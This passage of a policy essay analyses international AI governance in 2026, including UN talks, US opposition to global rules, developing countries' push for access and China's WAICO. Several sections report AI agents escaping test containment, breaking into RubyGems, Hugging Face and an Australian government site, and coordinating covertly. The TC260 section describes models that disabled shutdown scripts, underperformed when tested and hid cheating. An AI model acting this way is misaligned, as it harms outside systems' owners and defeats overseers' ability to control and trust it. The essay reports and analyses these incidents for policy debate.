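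The four areas include no safety measure for frontier AI. The co-chairs refer to risks and harms, but the four areas do not mention testing, thresholds, incident reports or loss of control. The passage on children comes closest to a duty, but it does not specify who must do the considering, what would count as having done it, or who would check.

Most of the four areas correspond closely to the subjects the resolution assigned to the Dialogue. The UN lists these subjects by cluster, and the table shows which of them are included in the areas of convergence.

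| Cluster discussed in Geneva | Subjects from the resolution | What the areas of convergence include | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects of AI | All of these effects | |
| Bridging AI divides | Gaps in capacity; open-source software, open data and open models | Gaps in capacity | Open software, data and models |
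| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Developing safe systems; making different countries' rules compatible | Compatible approaches | Developing safe systems |
| Human rights | Human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight | Human rights, especially for children | Transparency, accountability and human oversight |

The omissions in the last row are surprising because the resolution put all three of these familiar principles on the agenda. Delegates may have supported them so routinely that the co-chairs did not see them as emerging. As in New Delhi, access and capacity took up much of the space.

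"Convergence" is also the co-chairs' own judgement, and the delegations' statements give some reason for caution about it. An EJIL: Talk! analysis found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the G77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, and none to human rights in Japan's or Türkiye's. The EU, Australia and Uruguay, by contrast, asked for AI grounded in international human rights law. The analysis concludes that a rights-based approach divides governments. It also found very little in the statements about a forum that could stop AI from becoming a danger to peace or security. Universal access to the technology was the only recurring theme that, in its view, could produce commitments.

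The UN has already started work on that theme. Governments had asked a working group of UN agencies to map training and other capacity-building programmes, look for gaps and report to the Dialogue. In Geneva the group presented an online hub covering 623 such initiatives, only 87 of which involved more than one UN body, according to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The task is modest, but nobody received a similarly specific one on frontier safety.

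*Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) notes that the co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Some participants thought the way forward was clearer. Finlay (2026) argued in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* that the risks had already arrived and that a roadmap for dealing with them was available. If so, disagreement held back the talks in Geneva more than a shortage of ideas did.

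Velasco and colleagues want a more durable secretariat for the summits. The UN process has a secretariat, a mandate and a scientific panel, but its first round, in Geneva, produced no safety measure. That is early evidence of how much a secretariat might achieve, but one meeting is too little to settle the question, particularly as nobody had asked this one to negotiate safety measures.

### The Panel's first findings

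The Panel presented a preliminary report in Geneva on the first day of the Dialogue, less than five months after its members were appointed. In UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026), published as the report came out, Bengio said that AI was approaching or surpassing human abilities in many fields. He said it was also moving faster than scientists could understand it or governments could adapt, and he saw no sign of it stopping.

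If that is right, a yearly UN report can be out of date on the most capable models by the time ambassadors discuss it. The shorter thematic briefs that the Panel began publishing after Geneva partly address this problem. One of them, published as the General Assembly opened in September, covered AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. It described an attack by OpenAI's agents only two months earlier.

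### The incidents of summer 2026

That attack was the best documented of several incidents in which AI agents got into computer systems that they had no permission to enter:

- In May, OpenAI's agents were involved in an incident at RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. OpenAI later confirmed this.
- In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website and reached material that was not public. The site held a database of health statistics.
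- In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from the closed environments in which the company was testing them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days.
- Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests.

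*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the RubyGems, Hugging Face and Anthropic cases. According to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026), the Panel adds in its brief that the agents in the July attack coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

The most commonly proposed safety measure, a rule that developers must test a model before release, would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack or Anthropic's four cases. These began during tests, and the testing put outsiders at risk. Such a rule would also need to cover how developers contain a model during testing. A duty to report incidents would miss these cases if it applied only to models already on the market.

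No UN text required anyone to report any of this to other governments. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the June intrusion about three months later, on 23 September. The affected country and the developer were on different continents, so a national reporting rule in either place might not have applied in the other.

### The Security Council briefing

The limit on the Panel's military work does not apply to the Security Council, which has 15 members and is responsible for international peace and security. The Council's decisions can bind every UN member, and it has used this power before to make general rules about dangerous technology. In 2004, resolution 1540 obliged all countries to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. But any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, and they include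 the United States and China, where the leading AI developers are based.

The Council's earlier meetings on AI had dealt with other or broader subjects. Britain convened the first formal meeting in July 2023 and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to the *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* from Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work. South Korea organised a debate in September 2025 about how the Council could help countries use AI in line with international law. On 2 September 2026 the members held an informal dialogue, which the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* includes in its account of the Council's growing awareness of AI.

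France, which held the presidency that month, called the briefing of 23 September, and its foreign minister chaired it. It was the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged to the Council because AI makes it easier to obtain specialist knowledge in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that an attacker could use.

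Four people from outside government briefed the members: Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Bengio said the agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating. He acknowledged that many people suspect companies of exaggerating such dangers to advertise their products, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. Altman and Amodei appealed for international cooperation.

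Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reported that Hugging Face used AI to defend itself against the July attack Delangue described, and that it chose a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Developers build such restrictions to stop people from using a model for hacking, but in this case they hindered the victim. A rule requiring strong restrictions on hacking would need some exception for defenders, and governments would have to agree on who qualifies.

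The heads of two frontier AI developers addressed the Security Council, the one UN body that could turn their warnings into law. The United States and China took opposite positions, and the American representative, Michael Kratsios, warned against any drift towards global governance. The meeting was a briefing, at which the Council does not normally vote, and no decision followed.

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate that week, compared with five four years earlier. But the new arrangement on AI incidents that the NYU Center on International Cooperation identified was a narrow deal between the United States and China, made outside the UN's universal process.

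### What the second Dialogue has to produce

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 and will have the Panel's next annual report to consider. On 16 October 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as the Dialogue's co-chairs.

Williams and Cha have a harder job than López and Tammsaar had. Besides running the meeting, they must hold consultations between governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, which will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. For the first time in this process, governments themselves will have to agree on substance instead of relying on a summary of what others said.

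The task still requires little of governments. A priority area is only a subject, so they could finish by listing capacity-building, child protection and a few other topics that already had support in Geneva. They could also include something narrower, such as warning other countries when an AI agent breaks into systems abroad. The September review could then call for negotiations on it, but the negotiators would still have to fill in all six blanks.

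## The case against international rules

The US government does not want binding measures, so it does not see agreement on principles alone as a failure. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made this case at the UN Security Council in September 2025, at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and at the Council again in September 2026.

His message barely changed between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 he told the Council that the United States "totally" rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI (United Nations, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*). A year later he answered the warnings from Bengio, Altman and Amodei by saying that worries about control did not justify pausing development or constraining it with new global structures (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). The day before, President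 Trump had called international oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026).

This position is recent. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the first Trump administration endorsed the OECD principles and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. Under President Biden, the United States led a General Assembly resolution on AI and supported the Council of Europe's treaty.

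Kratsios's speeches run several arguments together, and some are much stronger than others.

### Slower adoption

Kratsios set out his case most fully in New Delhi, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He argued that AI does good only where people use it, and he called adoption the "critical bottleneck". He said central control would add delay and cost, and would hurt developing countries most because they are already falling behind and have less money and technical expertise. His example was nuclear power, which he said the world had abandoned for decades when it could have been "a foundation for a future of abundance".

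He also argued that a focus on safety "entrenches incumbents". A large company can afford lawyers and testers that a start-up cannot, so heavy rules may protect the firms they are meant to restrain. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the days since their leaders, Altman and Amodei, called for a slower pace, which gave sceptics some evidence for their doubts.

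The nuclear example is weaker than it looks. National regulators license reactors, so any excess caution was mostly national, and accidents such as Chernobyl did much to turn the public against the technology. Kratsios himself accepts that people need to trust AI before they will use it. He named a lack of trust and a lack of clear, predictable regulation as the two main limits on adoption in the United States.

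The argument is also stronger against broad licensing than against a narrow safety measure. If governments agreed that frontier developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, a clinic that wanted an AI diagnostic tool would face no extra requirements.

### Who would control a global body

Kratsios told the New Delhi audience that international efforts on AI are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". Voters can remove a national government but not an international body. An institution strong enough to control AI everywhere would also be worth taking over. In his 2025 speech to the Council, Kratsios warned that overregulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest".

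The rival he means is mainly China. According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, the White House complains in its July 2025 AI Action Plan that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. CSIS agrees that the Chinese Communist Party sees governance through the UN as a chance to weaken American leadership.

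A vote in November 2026 gives the worry some support. A General Assembly committee adopted a resolution on AI governance that Russia had drafted and that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored. Kommersant reported 79 votes in favour, 57 against and 42 abstentions, with a vote of the full Assembly due in December. The text calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system, wording that few Western governments would dispute. Yet Russia's deputy representative presented the result as a victory over Western states that had tried to stop it.

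China or Russia could use such votes to embarrass Washington, but they could hardly impose a rule on the United States, which has a veto in the Security Council and need not join any treaty. The danger of capture is greater for technical standards, because companies often have to follow them to sell abroad, whatever their own government thinks. Boycotting the talks does not remove that danger. CSIS argues that the American withdrawal leaves a leadership gap that China appears ready to fill.

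Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, called the American account of the UN's role a "misrepresentation". In *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, he says that regulation stays in "sovereign jurisdictions" and that the UN only provides platforms for cooperation. Gill addresses the fear of lost sovereignty, but he concedes much of Kratsios's other complaint, that such forums are symbolic.

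### National law and existing liability

Kratsios accepts some regulation, but he says that governance "must be local" because different peoples have different needs. He prefers rules for particular uses and sectors, with "smart updates" to existing laws. Under this approach, the agency that approves medical devices would also approve a diagnostic AI, and a bank supervisor would check a lending model. The officials would know their field, and companies would be familiar with the rules. If a product still caused harm, courts could make the company pay. Trump made the point more bluntly in September 2026, when he wrote that his administration already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

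Regulation by sector suits a finished product with a known use better than a frontier model, because a general-purpose model still in the laboratory belongs to no particular sector. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, before any medical or financial regulator would have had a reason to examine them. Liability applies only after the damage is done, and a company cannot compensate the victims of a disaster large enough to bankrupt it.

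The legislatures of California, New York and Illinois evidently thought existing law was not enough. Their statutes are still compatible with Kratsios's main claim that the people who live under a rule should elect the people who write it. At the Council in September 2026, he said that the American people's representatives would make laws for Americans and that other countries should do the same, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*.

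### Rules written too early

Kratsios objects to policy built on "speculative risks". The more general argument is that nobody yet knows which models will prove dangerous, or how, so a rule written now would be based on guesses. A treaty would be harder to correct than a statute because dozens of governments would have to agree to the change.

The blind spots of computing thresholds and pre-release testing are good evidence for this. But the argument supports rules that are easy to revise at least as well as it supports having none. It is also a poor objection to incident reporting, which produces the information later rules would need. And one of the risks stopped being speculative five months after the New Delhi speech, when Hugging Face was attacked.

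### Helberg's qualification

Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, described a more limited position at an Atlantic Council event in June 2026. He said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but that there was a conversation about the possible benefits of working with other countries on cybersecurity threats, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. He spoke of identifying "real-world harms that are worthy of coordination". According to Nextgov, he also said the administration had not yet decided where this would lead.

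Later that month, Helberg unveiled a Declaration on AI Opportunity in Washington and said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", as IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. The two statements are compatible, because a government can reject a global regulator and still agree with a few others on what to do about a particular threat. In September, for example, the United States reached a narrow deal with China on AI incidents.

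That makes the American position considerably narrower than "we totally reject global governance of AI". For example, governments could promise to warn one another within a day when an AI agent breaks into a system abroad. The promise would address a cybersecurity threat, would need no supranational body and could specify who must act, what they must do and by when. Nothing Helberg said rules it out, but officials who share Kratsios's worry about dialogue drifting towards governance might reject it if they saw it as the start of something larger.

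### Other states that want national control

*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) describes the White House and its allies as "lonely" in wanting AI to accelerate without government ground rules. Before the General Assembly met in September 2026, the leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, called for binding safety measures.

The United States has more support on who should decide. According to Xinhua, China's state news agency, Russia told the Council that month that states should decide at the national level how humans keep control of AI, and that any dialogue should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. Many developing countries also stressed their sovereignty when the UN set up its Dialogue and Panel.

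But they do not share the American reasons. A Russian diplomat had warned the Council a year earlier that a race in AI could create "existential risks", according to TASS's *Russia’s permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity*. Kratsios, by contrast, listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that threaten progress. Russia wants to keep talking at the UN, in formats where every government has to agree. It distrusts the Security Council for much the same reason that Washington distrusts other UN bodies. Russia's mission said that the Council's Western members might impose a self-interested approach on everyone else, the Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported.

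### Resilience instead of control

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the American researchers Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reach a partly similar conclusion through different reasoning. They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence.

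They urge governments to reform institutions and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience means being able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by two of the three, Narayanan and Kapoor, gives a simple example. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether it is for marketing or fraud, so filters on incoming mail protect people better than restrictions on the model. A country can install such defences without anyone else's consent, and they also work against a developer that ignores the rules.

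Kapoor and colleagues ask more of the state than the American government does. They treat the risks of AI as real and want public institutions to change a good deal, while Kratsios wants modest updates to existing frameworks and treats much of the concern about risk as ideology. Someone who accepted their view could share Washington's doubts about a global regulator and still think Washington does too little at home.

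Countries that focus on resilience still need international cooperation. A hospital can prepare better for an attack if it knows how the last one worked, but a company in another country may have that information. Strong defences also require money and skilled staff, which many governments lack.

### Risks that cross borders

Incidents such as the OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government website are the main difficulty for the view that national law is enough. Bengio told the Council in September that AI operating outside human control was a danger that no country "can contain alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Amodei said that managing the risks was "bigger than any one company" and global in scale.

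National law can reach some foreign developers. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put a model on the European market, wherever they are based. But the threat of losing customers works best for a market as large as the EU's, and the Act largely excludes research and testing before release. An agent that escapes from a test in California may reach a computer in Canberra even if nobody has sold the model there.

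A defender of the American position can reply that each government should control the developers on its own territory. Since many of the leading companies are American, firm regulation in the United States would also protect many people in other countries. That is a fair reply, but it leaves Australia's safety to American lawmakers whom Australians did not elect, the same complaint Kratsios makes about global bodies. It also leaves the United States no way to deal with a reckless developer in China except to defend itself or bargain with the Chinese government.

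### What Washington did in June 2026

In the same week as Helberg's remarks at the Atlantic Council, Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. It called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, so officials could check them for cybersecurity and national security risks. The order said it created no licensing requirement.

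On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events and concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. The White House added a voluntary pledge in September.

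Officials pulled two models from the market, which they would not have done if they had trusted the courts to deal with harm afterwards. Their decision is evidence against the claims that ordinary law and liability are sufficient and that the risks are speculative.

This action is consistent with the case against international rules. Kratsios recommends national action, and a national government took this step faster than any treaty body could have. If the models were dangerous, other countries benefited too.

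The episode fits his other standards less well. He wanted elected representatives to make the rules, but the executive acted under powers it already had. He also told the New Delhi audience that companies need regulatory certainty, but in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A foreign government that follows his advice and adopts American AI therefore has no published account of what officials check before a model's release, or what would make them withdraw it.

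## The case for putting access and development first

The United States fears that international rules would take away its control over AI, while many developing countries worry that others will write the rules without them. Most of these developing countries have no company that trains frontier models, and they see the talks on frontier safety as answering the concerns of the few countries that do. On this view, governments don't agree on safety measures because most of them would take on new duties without gaining computing power, data or skilled staff, and would have little say in what the duties were.

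### What developing countries ask for

The Group of 77, or G77, negotiates at the UN together with China. Uruguay spoke for the bloc at the first UN Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, where the Group of 77 (2026) described AI as "first and foremost, a development issue". The bloc accepted that transparency, accountability and human oversight are essential, but said that countries need "concrete support" to put them into practice. It made four requests:

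- permanent international help with building capacity, which would strengthen universities, research centres and regulators as well as train individuals
- voluntary funding for that work
- a Dialogue that connects policy discussions with technical help and partnerships
- better coordination between UN bodies.

The Group of 77 (2026) had been blunter in New York two months earlier, when it complained that a few countries and companies, mainly in the North, control the data, computing power and technology. It insisted that developing countries must not remain "mere consumers" and warned that restrictions on the flow of technology could widen the gap. Even attending the talks costs money, and in April the Group of 77 (2026) had asked for travel support for developing countries' representatives.

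In the May statement, the bloc also said that voluntary approaches alone could not deal with systemic risks. A government can therefore put development first and still want binding rules, which separates this view from Washington's.

The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank for developing countries, asked for more in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It wanted mandatory technology transfer, national control over the data that companies use to train models, and a proposed Global Fund on AI to help pay for infrastructure. It also called for outcomes that are "measurable, financed, and auditable". But neither the South Centre nor the G77 named a sum, a donor or a date, so their requests are nearly as vague as the safety principles.

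A smaller coalition led by China and Zambia, the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, already provides some training. In *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, Fu (2026) said the group had held four open meetings in two years and three workshops in China for nearly 200 representatives. He also wants the group to cooperate on computing power and data.

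### India's case as summit host

India made a similar argument from a stronger position. It has a large software industry, its government subsidises computing power for start-ups and researchers, and it hosted the first summit in the series held in a developing country. Prime Minister Narendra Modi, who co-chaired the Paris summit in February 2025, said there that governance meant ensuring access for all as well as managing risks. He said computing power, talent, data and money were scarcest in the global South.

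A year later India could set the agenda, and it made access the first theme of the New Delhi Declaration. But the endorsers only "took note" of the charter on access, so even access got no firm commitment.

### China's proposals

China often speaks alongside the G77, but it also builds frontier models. It could supply much of what those countries want, and any limits on frontier AI would apply to its own companies. Its proposals combine offers of development aid with calls for human control of AI and a central role for the UN.

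In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China published a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. Much of the plan concerns development, including infrastructure, data and skills, but it also calls for systems to test AI for risks and for countries to share information about threats. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, according to the Shanghai government's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025).

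The result was the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. In July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia among the founders. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China ratified the agreement on 6 November. China was the first country to do so, and WAICO had 38 founding members by then, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

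According to the chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026), WAICO's main aim is to close the gap in AI between richer and poorer countries. The chair listed no duty for members to test models or report incidents. Four of the statement's 15 points on AI in general deal mainly with security. They call for keeping AI under human control, "necessary guardrails" on large language models, clear limits on what agents may decide, and global emergency arrangements. None of the four has a deadline or a body to check compliance.

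Fu made a similar argument at the Security Council on 23 September 2026. According to Xinhua, he called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, and said that humans must always make the final decision when armed forces use AI. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and criticised exclusive blocs that force countries to take sides. The Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, in *中方强调AI发展不应政治化* (2026), reported sharper criticism from Fu, who said such blocs help a few powers to monopolise technology and seek "digital hegemony".

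Nine days earlier, China had released a much more detailed account of the risks, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote the framework under the guidance of China's internet regulator. The committee describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse when they detected a test, and broke into outside systems to raise their scores. It warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that people might lose control of the technology's speed and direction. It also wants work on common rules for catastrophic risks.

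The committee nevertheless calls innovation the first priority, and it classes other countries' export controls as a security risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. The framework is non-binding guidance. In an interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said regulators could still use it as a yardstick when supervising companies.

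### A sincere offer or a bid for influence

President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as a response to a call from the global South. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and said the organisation could become a leading institution. Guterres called it a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). That phrase describes WAICO's origin and is a fairly weak endorsement.

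The White House and CSIS suspect a bid for influence. Some groups in developing countries distrust both the US and China. Two networks of such groups complained that "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations" dominate AI and control more than 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026).

China also has a commercial interest in its proposals. Third World Network, citing the think tank RAND, reports that Chinese models received about 6% of visits to the main language-model sites in August 2025, compared with 93% for American ones. At the Geneva Dialogue, China's ambassador defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without pressure to take sides (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"*, 2026). As the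 smaller competitor, China would benefit most from that right.

Both readings can be true, since aid often serves the donor as well. A government deciding whether to join WAICO has more reason to ask how much computing power members will receive and who will decide how to share it. In November 2026 China was still setting the organisation up, so there was little to judge it by.

### Trading safety duties for access

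If most countries see too little benefit in safety duties, negotiators could offer them something else in the same agreement. In this approach, called issue linkage, each side gives way on the issue it cares about less in return for gains on the one it cares about more.

*Example: two deals that fail separately*

Suppose Country A has frontier developers and Country B is building large data centres. A wants B to require safety tests for any model that a company trains there. A would gain 5 points from this rule and B would lose 2. B wants cheap computing time from A for its universities, which would gain B 4 points and lose A 2. B would refuse the first deal by itself, and A would refuse the second. If they negotiate both together, A gains 3 points overall and B gains 2, so both have a reason to sign.

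Older treaties include similar trades. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, while the parties agreed to share peaceful nuclear technology. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its limits on certain chemicals. In 1990 the parties agreed on a fund to help those countries pay for replacing the chemicals. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

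India has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory because the treaty recognises five countries as nuclear powers and forbids all others to become one. An AI treaty that restrained newcomers more than the current leaders would invite the same objection.

Rich countries had a strong reason to pay China and India to limit their production of ozone-depleting chemicals, because both were likely to produce far more of them. They would lack that reason in an AI bargain with most developing countries, which have no frontier developers to restrain. These countries could still offer to report incidents, turn away developers trying to escape rules elsewhere, and buy only models that pass agreed tests. This last promise would matter to developers if several large markets made it together.

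Finding someone to supply the access would be harder. American companies control much of the computing power, but the US government does not want binding international duties, so it has little reason to offer access in exchange for them. China has shown more interest in supplying access, but to complete the trade it would have to accept safety duties for its own developers too.

### What an exchange might contain

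The requests made in Geneva could be granted in exchange for a narrow duty to report incidents. The terms in this table are only examples.

| Blank | Safety duty | Assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Every government that joins | Governments whose companies train frontier models |
| What triggers the duty? | Finding that an AI agent run from its territory has broken into a system abroad | A developing country joining the agreement |
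| What must they do? | Warn the affected country and explain how the attack worked | Pay for an incident-response team and provide computing time for testing models |
| By when? | 72 hours | At least a year before the new member's own duty begins |
| Who checks? | A small secretariat | The same secretariat, using published accounts |
| What follows a breach? | Loss of assistance or of other members' warnings | A delay to the new member's duty |

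Chinese researcher Chen Jing has suggested something close to part of this, a UN system for reporting vulnerabilities with technical help from both China and Western countries, according to *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026).

The form of access would matter a good deal, because donors can withdraw computing time or funding from a government that breaks its promises, but nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. China promotes open-source AI as a route to access, though TC260 acknowledges that people can strip the safeguards from open models and that developers cannot repair every copy. The committee also criticizes closed models because outsiders have trouble auditing their safety rules.

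### Whether access crowds out safety

Critics fear that this wider agenda pushes safety aside, and the summits' move from severe risks to access partly supports this. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) write that opportunities and access also came ahead of safety and human rights in Geneva. They work at Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research organisation, and object to the assumption that more access to AI is always good. They argue that it obscures who profits and whether AI works in development projects. They want the Dialogue to move towards mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines.

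Another concern is human rights, which EJIL: Talk! found missing from both the Group of Friends' statement and the G77's. In May the G77 had raised bias and the misuse of AI for surveillance, but without mentioning human rights. Uruguay, which delivered the G77 statement, did ask for AI grounded in human rights law when it spoke for itself, so the omission may reflect what such a large bloc could agree on more than what each member believes. Still, a bloc that avoids the subject to stay united is in a weak position to criticise a member that uses AI against its own citizens.

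The wider agenda does not explain why binding measures are missing elsewhere. No developing country belongs to the G7, yet the G7's code for frontier developers is voluntary. The ministers who met in Seoul were concerned mainly with safety but still put off the decision on thresholds. These cases also count against the developing countries' explanation. If the main obstacle were a poor bargain for those countries, the rich countries would probably have agreed on binding measures among themselves.

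### Capacity as a safety measure

Developing countries argue more convincingly that a government with nobody who can test a model or investigate an attack cannot carry out a safety measure, even if it signed willingly. To meet a 72-hour deadline, for example, officials need to notice a break-in, work out that an AI agent was responsible, and preserve the evidence. An agent could also use poorly defended computers in one country to attack another, so one government's lack of staff can put other countries at risk.

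The South Centre therefore asks for help building institutions that can "test, evaluate and verify AI systems". Trained evaluators would also give a developing country more influence, because its negotiators could question a frontier developer's test results instead of taking them on trust.

This argument applies only to some kinds of capacity. A testing laboratory or an incident-response team lowers risk directly. Cheap processors for start-ups may help a country's economy a lot but do little for safety, and wider use of AI without anyone to supervise it could increase the danger. The G77's request includes both kinds, listing regulators alongside universities and "innovation ecosystems". A donor that cared mainly about safety could support the regulators first.

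## The case for building up from shared principles

Many people close to the UN process think the talks are at an early stage and have not stalled. On this gradualist view, governments have to agree on what terms mean before they can agree on duties, because undefined duties are hard to negotiate and easy to evade. If they are right, the absence of binding measures in 2026 is weak evidence about what governments will have agreed by 2036.

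Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science and technology minister, and Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, led the Geneva session on safe AI. In their joint article of September 2026 they call the Dialogue "an important first step". They want developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds, to publish their safety protocols and to report incidents. But they would begin with what they call "no regret" actions:

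- a formal channel from the UN's scientific Panel to the diplomats
- a common reference baseline for safety, built from texts that already exist, such as the OECD principles, the Hiroshima code and engineering standards
- a trust fund so that poorer governments and groups can attend
- trials in which a few countries test how their different rules work together.

Civil society groups also saw the Dialogue as a start, calling it "a welcome beginning to a broader process" in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*. Joris de Mooij of the NYU Center on International Cooperation (CIC) considers the months before the second Dialogue more important because they will determine whether wide participation leads to a common political understanding.

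### Five steps from words to duties

The gradualists' proposals fit together as a sequence:

1. Governments agree on words. They settle, for example, whether an "AI incident" includes a break-in that hurts nobody.
2. They build a shared body of evidence, so that they can argue about what to do instead of about what happened.
3. They adopt common reporting formats, so that a regulator in one country can compare its reports with those from another.
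4. Standards bodies write down in detail how to do the work, such as how to test a model for hacking skills and what to record.
5. Governments make some of those standards compulsory, through national laws or a treaty.

Each step is supposed to make the next one easier. A government that already collects incident reports in a common format gives up little by promising to share them, and it knows roughly how many there will be.

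Work has begun on the first four steps. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, suggests that the second Dialogue's co-chairs use the Panel's findings as a "trusted scientific compass." On formats, OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann, speaking in New Delhi, stressed coordinated transparency and incident reporting, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Countries would not need identical laws. A speaker in Geneva, quoted by the UN-led digital trade partnership eTrade for all, described effective governance as "the ability to connect different approaches" through shared standards and evidence.

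California, New York and Illinois skipped this sequence and imposed duties without waiting for an international standard. A single legislature can do that because it can set its own definitions, whereas governments negotiating with one another have to agree on them.

### Why states choose soft law first

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) gives the best-known explanation of why states often prefer weaker agreements. Abbott and Snidal judge an agreement by how strongly it obliges states, how precise it is, and how far it hands interpretation and enforcement to a third party such as a court. They call an agreement soft if it is weak on any of these, so even a binding treaty is soft if its duties are vague.

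Soft law has three advantages in their account. The first is that it is easier to agree on. Governments negotiate the wording of a binding text closely, and many then need their legislature's approval. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present.

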